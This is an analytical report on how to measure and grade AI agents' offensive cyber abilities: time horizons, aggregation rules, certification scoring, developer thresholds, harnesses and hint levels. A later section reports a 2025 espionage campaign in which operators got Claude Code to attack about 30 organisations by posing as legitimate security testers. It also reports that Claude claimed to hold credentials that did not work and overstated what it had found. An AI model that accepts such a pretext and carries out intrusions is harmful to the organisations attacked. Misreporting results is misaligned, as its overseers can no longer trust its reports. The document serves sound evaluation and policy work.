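In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the slower pace and almost sixfold at the faster one. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, but AISI could not tell by how much because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six on every attempt within the token limit, and solved the sixth on every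 attempt when the limit was removed.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar pace from Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals and used a 50% success threshold. Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 3.2 hours, according to figures quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). This is not comparable with AISI's horizons, because tasks that a model solves 50% of the time are usually much longer than those it solves 80% of the time.

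AISI cautions that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard. A three-hour horizon therefore doesn't make a model equal to an expert working for three hours. An expert who can manage a three-hour task can usually do ten-minute ones too, but a model with that horizon may fail some of them every time.

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it, then compared this with how long people took. Difficulty for AI explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time on METR's software tasks, but only 45% on Cybench, a set of challenges from security competitions. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the researchers used METR's tasks to fit the conversion between difficulty and time, and because Cybench's human times come from whoever solved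 each challenge first. Even so, human working time seems to be only a rough guide to how difficult security tasks are for AI models.

A combined horizon can also hide a large gap between skills. Suppose half of a test's tasks involve exploit writing and half involve movement between machines. An agent succeeds half the time on exploit tasks that take an expert 10 hours, but on movement tasks it succeeds half the time at only 10 minutes. If its success falls equally steeply with the logarithm of task length in both areas, its combined success rate is 50% at about 77 minutes. At that length, it solves most of the exploit tasks and few of the movement tasks. With an 80% threshold, the combined horizon falls below 10 minutes, because even with a perfect record on exploits the agent would have to solve 60% of the movement tasks, and it solves only half of them at 10 minutes.

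### Ordering models and matching them to people

Suppose testers grade three models on operations and exploit writing, using human skill levels from 1 to 5. The models score 1, 2 and 3 on operations and 3, 4 and 5 on exploit writing. Each model is one level above the previous one at both skills, so the two sets of scores have a correlation of 1, a general factor explains all of the variance, and one number is enough to rank the models on both skills.

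Suppose a human team in tier 1 scores (1, 1), a team in tier 2 scores (2, 2), and so on up to (5, 5). None of the three models matches any tier. The middle model writes exploits like a tier 4 team and runs operations like a tier 2 team. Its average score is 3, but a tier 3 team is better at operations and worse at exploits.

A factor analysis of the models alone cannot detect this mismatch, because its first step rescales each skill's scores to an average of 0, which removes the mismatch. If all three models were two levels worse at writing exploits, they would match tiers 1, 2 and 3 exactly, but the correlation and the general factor would not change. A general factor therefore supports ranking models against each other, but to claim that a model is equivalent to a human team, a tester also needs to know how well people perform on each skill.

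Adding people to the table helps only if the analyst looks at more than the share of variance explained. With the five human tiers added to the three models, the correlation falls to 0.73, but the first component still explains 86% of the variance. From that percentage alone, an analyst might conclude that one scale fits everyone, even though it fits none of the models.

The same difficulty arises with real scores, though these don't measure intrusion. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, compares AI models with nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single index can rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions,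 so the lab fitted separate scores for four skills. It found the best models above every human group in scientific knowledge and, in August 2026, about level with skilled generalists on long tasks with tools. On abstract puzzles they were still below the experts.

The exact positions are uncertain. The lab had scores for only 6% of possible test-taker and benchmark combinations, and four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on long tasks. To get a stable answer, it also had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, which is close to the assumption behind tier labels. The raw scores depend less on these choices. On the hardest version of the science test, skilled generalists score 22%, experts 81% and the best model 95%.

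An index built from model results has no human units. Epoch AI calls a value on its Capabilities Index "an abstract number" and translates it into expected scores on particular benchmarks. The distances between models also depend partly on how the analyst builds the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same improvement as one from 115 to 130.

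In the invented example, the tester can still make the weaker claim that the best model, which scores (3, 5), is at least as good as a tier 3 team at both skills and no better than a tier 5 team at either. The same reasoning puts the weakest model between tiers 1 and 3. As long as both skills improve at the same rate, each new model will be higher on the scale, but its range of possible tiers will be just as wide.

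## Turning several scores into one grade

To report a single tier for an agent scored on several skills, a tester needs an aggregation rule, which turns the scores into one grade. The choice of rule can matter as much as the scores. Two testers who apply different rules to identical results can rank the same two agents in opposite orders, even if neither makes an arithmetic mistake.

Take two invented agents. Testers have graded both on five skills, using tiers from 1 to 6 that they matched to human teams.

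| Skill | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws | 5 | 3 |
| Writing exploits | 5 | 3 |
| Running known tools | 3 | 3 |
| Moving between machines | 2 | 3 |
| Recovering from a failed step | 2 | 3 |

Agent A is much like the agent in the file-transfer example. Agent B is a tier 3 attacker at everything.

### Five aggregation rules

The mean adds the scores and divides by their number, so strengths make up for weaknesses at a fixed rate. An extra tier in exploit writing cancels a missing tier in recovery.

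If an agent's grade is the minimum of its scores, its worst skill sets the grade, and strengths elsewhere can't raise it. With the maximum, the grade comes from the agent's best skill, so weaknesses don't lower it.

The product multiplies the scores. Strengths still make up for weaknesses, but in proportion, so doubling one score cancels out halving another. If any score is zero, the grade is zero.

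A gate sets a pass mark on one or more skills and fails any agent that misses it, however good its other scores are. Agents that pass then get a grade by some other rule. For example, a tester could require at least tier 3 at moving between machines and then grade each passing agent by the mean of its scores.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.4 | 3 | A |
| Minimum | 2 | 3 | B |
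| Maximum | 5 | 3 | A |
| Product | 300 | 243 | A |
| Gate of 3 on movement, then the mean | Fails | 3 | B |

The rules can rank the two agents differently only because each agent is better than the other at some skill. If one agent were at least as good at every skill and better at one, none of these rules would rank it lower.

A tester can also give the skills different weights before taking the mean. A is two tiers ahead on each of its two best skills and one tier behind on each of its two worst, so it keeps its lead as long as movement and recovery together get less than twice the combined weight of flaw finding and exploit writing. A tester might well give them more than that for a network where everything valuable is several machines away from the entry point.

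### The spacing between tiers

Tiers are ordinal, so their numbers give an order but not a distance. Tier 4 is above tier 3, but nobody has established that the step between them is as large as the step from tier 2 to tier 3. Any other rising sequence of numbers could replace 1 to 6 without changing the order.

Suppose the testers relabel the six tiers as 1, 2, 5, 5.5, 6 and 7, keeping their order. Agent A's scores become 6, 6, 5, 2 and 2, with a mean of 4.2. B's scores all become 5, so its mean is 5. B now leads, although neither agent has changed. The mean of ordinal tiers is therefore not meaningful, because which agent ranks higher depends on labels chosen for convenience.

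A has the higher mean exactly when the distance from tier 3 to tier 5 is greater than the distance from tier 2 to tier 3. Those distances are 2 and 1 with the labels 1 to 6, but 1 and 3 with the new labels, so A has the higher mean only with the first set. A tester who reports that A is better on average is assuming, probably without noticing, that the distance from tier 3 to tier 5 is the greater one.

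Real units, such as dollars, would help. RAND's second, third and fifth levels come with budgets of up to $10,000, $1 million and $1 billion. If A's and B's scores were RAND levels, the average of those budgets would be about $400 million for A and $1 million for B. If the testers instead counted each tenfold increase from $1 as one step, the averages would be 6.4 and 6. A leads either way, but by far more when the testers average dollars. The testers would also have to believe that a budget measures an agent's skill.

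The minimum and the maximum rank the agents the same way after the tiers are relabelled, because each picks out one score instead of adding scores together. So does the median, the middle score, which is 3 for both agents. But all three rules require a tier to mean the same thing for every skill. Suppose a stricter panel regrades only flaw finding, leaving A at tier 5 and moving B from tier 3 to tier 1. A is still ahead on that skill, as it was before, but it now leads on the minimum too, by 2 to 1.

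Multiplying the tier numbers is no safer. If the testers had numbered the tiers from 0 to 5 instead of 1 to 6, A's product (4 × 4 × 2 × 1 × 1) and B's product (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2) would both be 32.

Multiplication makes more sense when the scores are chances of success. Suppose an intrusion has five stages, one for each skill, and an agent has to get through all of them. Against a particular network, tier 2 skill gives a 40% chance of getting through a stage, tier 3 gives 70% and tier 5 gives 95%. If the stages are independent, A succeeds 10% of the time and B 17%. If the first server holds all the valuable data, the agent only has to find a flaw and exploit it, and A succeeds 90% of the time and B 49%. Each of these numbers has a definite meaning, but it describes an agent against one target, and a tier label is supposed to hold for targets in general.

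### A curve instead of a rule

Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing one rule by applying many. The scores they used measure general intelligence and date from 2025, so they illustrate the method, not the ability of current models.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides human cognition into ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and speed, gives each a weight of 10%, and scores AI models against a well-educated adult. GPT-5 scored 58% overall, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

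Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that an average lets brilliant mathematics make up for having no lasting memory. He replaced the average with the power mean, a family of rules controlled by an exponent p. For n scores between 0 and 1, it is

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so Fourati uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. At p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as p goes towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

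A single zero makes a geometric or harmonic mean zero, so Fourati replaces any score below one millionth with one millionth. The size of this floor has a large effect on GPT-5's result, because one of its scores is zero. Fourati considers the floor too small to affect the scores, which is true of the non-zero ones. The table compares his figures with those from a floor of 1%.

| Rule | Floor of one millionth | Floor of 1% |
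|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean (p = 1) | 58% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 50% | 52% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 16% | 39% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 21% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 9% |
| Average over the curve from p = −1 to p = 1 | 24% | 36% |

The geometric mean changes between the two columns only because a different value replaces GPT-5's zero score. The nine non-zero scores multiply to about 0.0091. Multiplying that by one millionth in place of the zero and taking the tenth root gives 0.16, while using 0.01 gives 0.39.

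A floor of 1% is reasonable, because few tests can distinguish an ability of zero from one of 1%, and cyber ranges can't. An agent with a 20% chance of finishing a range would fail all ten of its runs about one time in nine. If a tester records that result as a zero and multiplies the scores together, the agent's grade depends mostly on a floor that someone chose to prevent a software error.

Fourati recommends using the average over the curve, partly because it agrees with harder tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored roughly 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to the model's 24% than to its 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scored on a different reasoning test. This is weak evidence, since it covers only two models, each compared with a different test. With the 1% floor, GPT-5's 24% would become 36%, about twice its higher puzzle score.

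His curve is more useful for showing how a ranking depends on the rule. On their original tiers, B's power mean is 3 for every p, because all its scores are equal. A's falls from 3.4 at p = 1 to 2.9 at p = −1 and crosses B's near p = −0.5. Averaging from p = −1 to 1 puts A ahead by 3.1 to 3, but starting from p = −3 puts B ahead by 3 to 2.9. So averaging over the curve still involves choosing a rule, since somebody has to decide where the curve begins.

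Fourati stops at −1 because he wants a measure that moves when a model improves, and the minimum doesn't change until the weakest ability gets better. In his example, raising GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 30% lifts the geometric mean from 16% to 55% but the ordinary mean only from 58% to 61%. That sensitivity is useful for tracking progress towards a goal, but a defender who wants to know whether an intruder can get past a particular alarm has no such reason to stop at −1. Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence and suggests reporting the ordinary mean alongside the stricter measure.

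### Adding points for an attack

Product certification already has an official rule of this kind. Common Criteria is an international standard for checking the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. Its handbook for evaluators, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), has an annex that defines "attack potential", a measure of how demanding an attack is that adds up points for several factors. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure devices. His *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (2026) lists the lowest and highest points for each factor.

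| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (multiple experts) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several bespoke items) |

The evaluator adds the points, and the total places the attack in one of five grades: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High or Beyond High. A product is then certified as resistant to attackers up to a certain grade. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish defence procurement agency FMV, gives the example of AVA_VAN.2, an assessment level that covers attackers with Basic potential. At this level, flaws that take more than Basic potential to exploit may remain in the product, and the evaluator only has to report those that an Enhanced-Basic attacker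 could exploit.

Because the rule adds points, a high score on one factor can offset a low score on another. Time counts the most. Its scores span 18 points, one more than the ranges for expertise and equipment combined. This weighting is reasonable for human teams, since months of skilled work are expensive and few attackers can afford them.

Suppose a flaw would take multiple experts more than six months to find and exploit, using public documents, unlimited access and ordinary computers. The attack scores 19 for time and 8 for expertise, a total of 27. If an AI agent then does the same work in three days, the time score falls to 1. The total is 9 if the evaluator still counts the agent's skill as that of multiple experts, or 1 if the evaluator counts only the person who started the agent and that person is a layman. The product hasn't changed, but a flaw that an evaluator once left in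 place as too hard to exploit may now be within a Basic attacker's reach.

It isn't obvious whose expertise should count. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, give some support for counting the operator's. From their research at RAND, they conclude that the AI of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, people with AI assistance gained no statistically significant advantage and almost never solved the harder challenges.

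O'Donoghue's group now lists "Agentic AI (new topic)" among the factors that determine how long it takes to find a vulnerability and build an exploit. The group also separates two kinds of expertise, general skill in analysing software and experience with a particular type of product. An agent may well have more general skill than product experience, in which case even the single expertise score hides an uneven profile.

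The points work badly as a grade for the agent itself. If a tester graded agents by the highest-scoring attack they can complete, a slow agent that needs seven months and help from multiple experts would get 27 points, while a fast agent that does the same job in three days for a layman would get 1. The better agent would get the lower grade. The tester can avoid this by scoring each attack by the effort a human team would need, but that requires human results for every attack.

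Even with those results, the total would describe only part of an intrusion, because the five factors cover only what it takes to break one product. They don't score moving quietly to the next machine or noticing that a password has stopped working, which are agent A's weak points. O'Donoghue makes a related complaint that the smartcard version of the method hardly covers attacks with several parts. That version at least has separate scores for finding an attack and carrying it out, so an evaluator can see which of the two an agent has made easier, until the scores are added into one total.

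### "And" and "or" in safety thresholds

AI developers publish thresholds at which a model's cyber abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The wording of these thresholds acts as an aggregation rule, though developers don't present it as one. A threshold that lists several abilities joined by "or" works like a maximum, because a model can cross it with its best ability alone. If the abilities are joined by "and", the model needs all of them, so its weakest ability decides the result, as with a minimum.

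*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, collects the thresholds of six member developers. The wordings date from January 2026 and may have changed since. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February.

| Developer and level | What a model has to make possible | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sophisticated destructive attacks, for example through zero-day exploit chains, complex malware or large, hard-to-detect intrusions | "Or" |
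| Amazon | A moderately skilled person finds valuable new vulnerabilities and automates their exploitation | "And" |
| Meta | Three outcomes: taking over a well-protected company network, finding and exploiting critical zero-days, or causing widespread losses through fraud | Listed separately |
| Google DeepMind | Additional expected harm on a severe scale from high-impact attacks | One overall quantity |
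| Microsoft, Critical | A low-skilled person finds and exploits major vulnerabilities, or well-resourced experts carry out new strategies against hardened targets | "And" within "or" |
| OpenAI, High | Automated operations from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | "And" within "or" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or new attack strategies carried out from only a high-level goal | "And" within "or" |

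Suppose each threshold required tier 4 skill. Agent A would cross Anthropic's threshold, which requires only one of the listed routes, because A is excellent at zero-days. Agent B would not. A would also cross Amazon's threshold, which requires both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, because A scores 5 at both. A's poor movement and recovery wouldn't matter, because a minimum covers only the listed skills and Amazon doesn't list those two.

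When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox, the model was excellent at finding flaws but rarely managed to exploit them. On that evidence, it would meet the discovery half of Amazon's threshold but not the exploitation half. It would therefore not cross the threshold, which joins the two halves with "and", but it would have crossed if Amazon had written "or".

OpenAI's High level combines both kinds of rule. In symbols, it is roughly

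max(min(finding, exploiting), whole operation).

If A's ability to run a whole operation is only as good as its weakest skill, A scores 2 for that ability, so the formula gives max(5, 2) = 5. For B it gives max(3, 3) = 3. OpenAI would therefore treat A as the more dangerous model, even though B is better at getting through a network. The Critical level has a similar structure but is stricter, because the targets are hardened critical systems and people give no help beyond setting a goal.

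Meta's list keeps more information because it could show, for example, that model A had reached the zero-day outcome but not the network outcome. But if Meta responded the same way whenever a model reached any of the three outcomes, the list would work just like a rule that joined them with "or".

Google DeepMind's wording refers to expected harm and doesn't mention any skills. Expected harm is calculated by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results, so many moderate attacks can count as much as one disaster. This is closer to taking a weighted sum of scores than to taking the minimum or maximum.

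A developer has good reason to prefer "or", because overlooking a dangerous model could do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. A criminal who is good at moving through networks could use A for the exploit and do the rest by hand. A company hiring a substitute for a tier IV red team has the opposite concern, because an attacker that gets stuck on the first server never tests the inner defences. The company could reasonably use the minimum score and reject A, while A's developer uses the maximum and restricts it.

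Adding tests makes both the "or" rule and the "and" rule more vulnerable to measurement errors. Suppose a developer runs ten tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a dangerous ability. Under the "or" rule, a harmless model has about a 40% chance of crossing the threshold by mistake. Under the "and" rule, if each test has a 5% chance of missing a real ability, a model that has all ten abilities has about a 40% chance of wrongly falling below the threshold. If the scores are averaged instead, errors tend to cancel out as the number of tests grows.

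In practice, the connecting words do not fully determine the grade. Frontier Model Forum reports that nearly all the thresholds concern how much help a model gives people, and several require this help to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without defining the word. It recommends deciding from several evaluations taken together, but concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. A developer that follows this advice combines the scores by judgement, so an outsider with the same scores could not reliably work out the decision.

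### A reversal in AgentCyberRange

In AgentCyberRange, the order of Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max depends on the rule used to combine their scores, at least on a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 came second of six on the web track but tied for fourth on post-exploitation. Qwen 3.7 Max came fourth on the web track and second on post-exploitation. The table applies several rules to the single-attempt scores that Liu and colleagues report, whereas the scores given earlier for these tracks combined three attempts.

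| Single attempt | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen 3.7 Max | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 16.4% | 10.9% | Opus |
| Post-exploitation | 12.2% | 19.5% | Qwen |
| Mean of the two tracks | 14.3% | 15.2% | Qwen |
| Minimum | 12.2% | 10.9% | Opus |
| Maximum | 16.4% | 19.5% | Qwen |
| All targets pooled | 15.2% | 13.2% | Opus |

The last row needs some explanation. The web track has 110 vulnerabilities, and the post-exploitation percentages are consistent with 41 targets. Averaging the two track scores weights them equally, while pooling all 151 targets gives the web track almost three quarters of the weight. The two methods put different agents ahead, but because both are averages, a tester could easily use either without thinking of it as a choice.

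The reversal is fragile, though, because it depends on a lead of only three targets. Qwen's post-exploitation score corresponds to 8 successes on 41 targets, and Opus's to 5. If all the targets were equally hard, two equally good agents would differ by three or more successes over 40% of the time. When Liu and colleagues averaged three attempts, Opus was ahead on both tracks, so it ranks higher whether the grade is the mean, the minimum or the maximum of the two scores.

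Opus's post-exploitation scores exclude its 12 refusals. That is reasonable for a tester who wants to know what the model can do, but a company that plans to use the model as its red team would have to count the refusals as failures, and Opus could then fall behind Qwen again.

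## Grading the agent alone, with tools, or with a human operator

A language model by itself only produces text, so to break into a system it needs a harness or a person to run its commands and return the results. When Liu and colleagues scored six agents on AgentCyberRange, each agent was a model paired with a harness, such as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 have no harness of their own, so they ran in Claude Code, which is made by a competitor, Anthropic. The scores therefore partly reflect differences between the harnesses as well as the models.

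A tier label is therefore incomplete unless the tester says whether it describes a model in a particular harness or the same model and harness directed by a human operator. The difference can be large, because a weakness that limits the agent alone may not matter when the operator supplies the missing skill.

### A partner with the missing skill

Suppose an agent writes exploits at tier 5 but plans at tier 2. A human planner has the opposite skills, and an all-rounder is at tier 3 in both. Under the minimum rule, where the worst skill sets the grade, the agent and the planner are each in tier 2. If they work together and the better partner handles each skill, the pair's grade is

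min(max(5, 2), max(2, 5)) = 5.

| Attacker | Exploits | Planning | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Planner | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| All-rounder | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent with planner | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent with all-rounder | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The all-rounder has a higher grade than the planner but is a worse partner for this agent. To work out the pair's tier, you need to know the partners' separate skills, not just their tiers. A defender who heard that a tier 2 criminal had rented a tier 2 agent would have no reason to expect a tier 5 attack.

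The formula assumes that skills combine without loss, which is doubtful because the partners have to pass information to each other. Suppose the agent gets the exploit work right 90% of the time and the planning 20% of the time, while the planner gets the exploit work right 20% of the time and the planning 90%. Each would succeed alone in 18% of operations, and together they would succeed in 81% if nothing were lost between them. But if each handover has a 30% chance of ruining the operation, one handover cuts the pair's success rate to 57%, and five cut it to 14%, below the 18% that either partner achieves alone.

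A human and an agent with different skills can cover each other's weaknesses, but the same difference makes handovers risky. A planner who can't write exploits will find it hard to tell whether the agent's exploit worked. Partners can also catch each other's mistakes, though, so a pair may do better than the formula predicts.

### People with chatbots, and agents with almost no help

RAND has tested both people using AI and AI agents working nearly alone on the same set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver attacks a system to find a hidden piece of text. In the first study, novices and more technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity, had eight hours to work on the challenges. Sperisen and colleagues report that help from the leading chatbots of August 2025 made no statistically significant difference. In April 2026, the researchers gave the challenges to Claude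 Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people intervened only when programs stopped responding.

Comparing the two studies doesn't show whether the people were holding the AI back, because the second study both used newer models and let them run commands directly instead of advising a person. The statistically insignificant result also doesn't show that the chatbots were useless, since a small benefit could have gone undetected.

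In the second study, one model came across progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, and used it to save time and money. For that solution, RAND was therefore grading the work of two agents, although it looked like the work of one.

The main consequence for tier labels is at the bottom of the scale. The Defense Science Board's tier I attackers run code that others have made. Sperisen and colleagues point out that these attackers used to need a more skilled programmer to prepare their scripts, even for known flaws, and that Claude Code can now write and run the scripts on demand. A tier I attacker with an agent can therefore do some tier II work without learning anything. The challenges had no active defenders, so the studies don't show whether such an attacker could cope with a security team.

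### A harness that does part of the work

Software can supply a missing skill too. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of this. It tried a system from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. The networks had known flaws and no defenders.

Singer and colleagues first examined how existing systems failed on ten of the networks. With an ordinary command line, between 47% and 90% of the models' commands were irrelevant to any working route, and the models often carried out the relevant steps incorrectly. The researchers also tried PentestGPT, which recommends commands for a person to type. They typed what it recommended, and it stopped after at most six commands. The person working with the model contributed no skill, so even the label "with a human operator" needs more detail.

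Incalmo leaves the planning to the model and handles most of the execution. The model chooses from five kinds of task: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining privileges, searching for information and copying data out. Conventional programs turn each task into commands, using a library of existing exploits when needed. Other software records what the attacker has learned about the network, suggests possible routes and keeps control of captured machines.

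With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo captured at least one valuable target on 37 of the 40 networks. The same model with a command line did so on 3. Each system had five attempts per network, and a network counted if any attempt succeeded. Incalmo succeeded on all five attempts on 28 networks and captured all the valuable targets on only 9.

Singer and colleagues then removed parts of Incalmo to see which ones mattered, using ten of the networks:

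- When they replaced the five tasks with 19 smaller ready-made actions, such as reading a file, none of ten models succeeded on any network.
- When they took away the model's access to the network record and the suggested routes, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks.
- When they replaced all the conventional programs with Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was also the planner, it failed on all three networks they tried. Replacing one program at a time often worked.

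These results cast some doubt on the idea that agents fail at long operations because they can't plan. On these networks, even the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 could plan well enough once other software carried out the steps. With Incalmo, it copied the data from every database in a simulation of the 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, while Sonnet 4 with a command line got a single file. But Incalmo also made the planning easier, because choosing a few large tasks takes fewer decisions than choosing many small actions. Some planning mistakes also remained on the three networks where Incalmo never succeeded. There, the model didn't seem to understand that a scan from inside a network can find machines that a scan from outside misses.

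The 37 successes don't justify giving Sonnet 4 a high tier, because much of the expertise was in software that people had written. In a summary of the project's first results, Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with the test scenarios in mind, and that real networks would require new ones.

Later models needed the toolkit less. In Anthropic's comparison on the Equifax simulation, Sonnet 3.5 got in with Incalmo but stopped before finding a target when it had only standard tools. Sonnet 4.5 got in without Incalmo. An Anthropic update quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that Sonnet 4.5 copied all the simulated personal data and could succeed on a minority of the networks without the toolkit. It identified the Equifax flaw immediately, which is less impressive because the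 breach is one of the most famous in history.

CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 4.5 still had "a critical gap" in its ability to run mostly autonomous operations from start to finish. Within months, Claude Mythos Preview was completing the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step range. The next model may have a skill that the current one needs its harness to supply, so testers have to repeat the grading with each new model even if the harness stays the same.

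### Hints in place of a partner

A tester can imitate a well-informed partner by giving the agent hints. Liu and colleagues ran AgentCyberRange at three levels of information:

| Level | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The address of an entry point |
| 1 | Also which pages are vulnerable | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of each flaw | Also specific flaws or weaknesses, such as where to find leaked credentials |

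From level 0 to level 2, GPT-5.5's average success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on web applications and from 31.7% to 46.3% on company networks.

The most useful kind of hint differed between the two tracks. On web applications, most agents improved substantially when told which pages were vulnerable, in one case by almost 22 percentage points, while knowing the type of flaw added less. On company networks, several agents got little help from a network map, because they still had to work out which machines were weak and how to get from one to the next. Learning about specific weaknesses helped more. Such an agent might therefore gain little from a human partner with a network diagram but a lot from one who knew where the passwords were.

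Real partners rarely know as much as the people who built the test, so results with hints may overstate how much a person could help. But the agent got all its hints at the start, whereas a person could step in whenever it got stuck. Even at level 2, GPT-5.5 failed on two thirds of the web flaws and more than half of the network targets. Under the minimum rule, a partner who makes up for the agent's weakest skill raises its grade only to the level of its next weakest skill.

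Liu and colleagues also tried a specialised harness, PentestGPT-V2, on hard cases that none of the six agents had solved without hints, including the route through the company wiki. It had the same tools and budget but also failed. It could do basic reconnaissance and test for flaws, but it didn't build on partial successes. The researchers conclude that specialised orchestration alone doesn't remove the main obstacles. PentestGPT-V2 might still do better than a general harness on easier cases, which this test didn't include.

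The contrast with Incalmo is probably due more to the tasks than to the idea of a specialised harness. Incalmo's networks had known flaws that its programs could exploit. The wiki route in AgentCyberRange ended with a flaw that the agent had to discover in source code, so a library of existing exploits would not have helped much.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-documented case of people and an agent attacking real targets together is the 2025 espionage campaign that Woodward and Rogoyski describe. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

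Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote attack code, tested stolen credentials, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. To get Claude to cooperate, they told it they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences.

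The 80% to 90% figure is a rough measure of activity. Anthropic inferred it from the volume, speed and pattern of requests, and doesn't define a unit of tactical work. It is an even worse measure of skill, because a decision that takes a minute can matter more than an hour of scanning.

The figures for individual stages are more informative. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At that rate, one operator could run 6 to 120 break-ins at once. The Board treats scale as a major difference between tiers III and IV, so an agent could move a small team up the tiers even if it were no better at hacking than the people it replaced.

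But Claude's mistakes slowed this supervision. For example, it claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered the need to check all of Claude's results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This is the handover problem from the planner's side, and the group could deal with it only because it had people who could recognise a false claim.

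Claude also worked with the control software, which tracked the state of each attack, moved operations from one phase to the next and gave Claude small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The hacking tools were mostly standard and open-source.

### Which tier each would receive

The campaign, its operators and the model would get different tiers on the Board's scale, with different degrees of confidence.

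The campaign as a whole looks like tier IV in organisation, since it was well resourced, professionally coordinated and state-sponsored. Its technique could be as low as tier II. Claude found flaws in the targets' systems and wrote code to exploit them, but Anthropic doesn't report any zero-days in widely used software. The campaign's STIX ratings would be similarly split, with "government" for resources and perhaps only "intermediate" for sophistication, because the attackers made skilled use of existing tools.

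The operators are harder to assign to a tier. They built the control software and knew enough to check Claude's claims, which suggests at least tier II. They may be much more skilled than that, since a state group had little reason to expose its best techniques.

This evidence isn't enough to assign the model a tier of its own. The model did work that would normally require several kinds of specialist, but it worked inside software built for the purpose, with people approving the important steps and catching its errors. Anthropic also doesn't name the version of Claude, so nobody could reliably match the campaign to the model's test results.

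Anthropic later gave GTG-1002 a single score. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, using a scale from 0 to 100. The score adds up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. GTG-1002 received 100, although it used only 30 catalogued attack techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk attackers. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to the harness that let Claude chain the techniques together.

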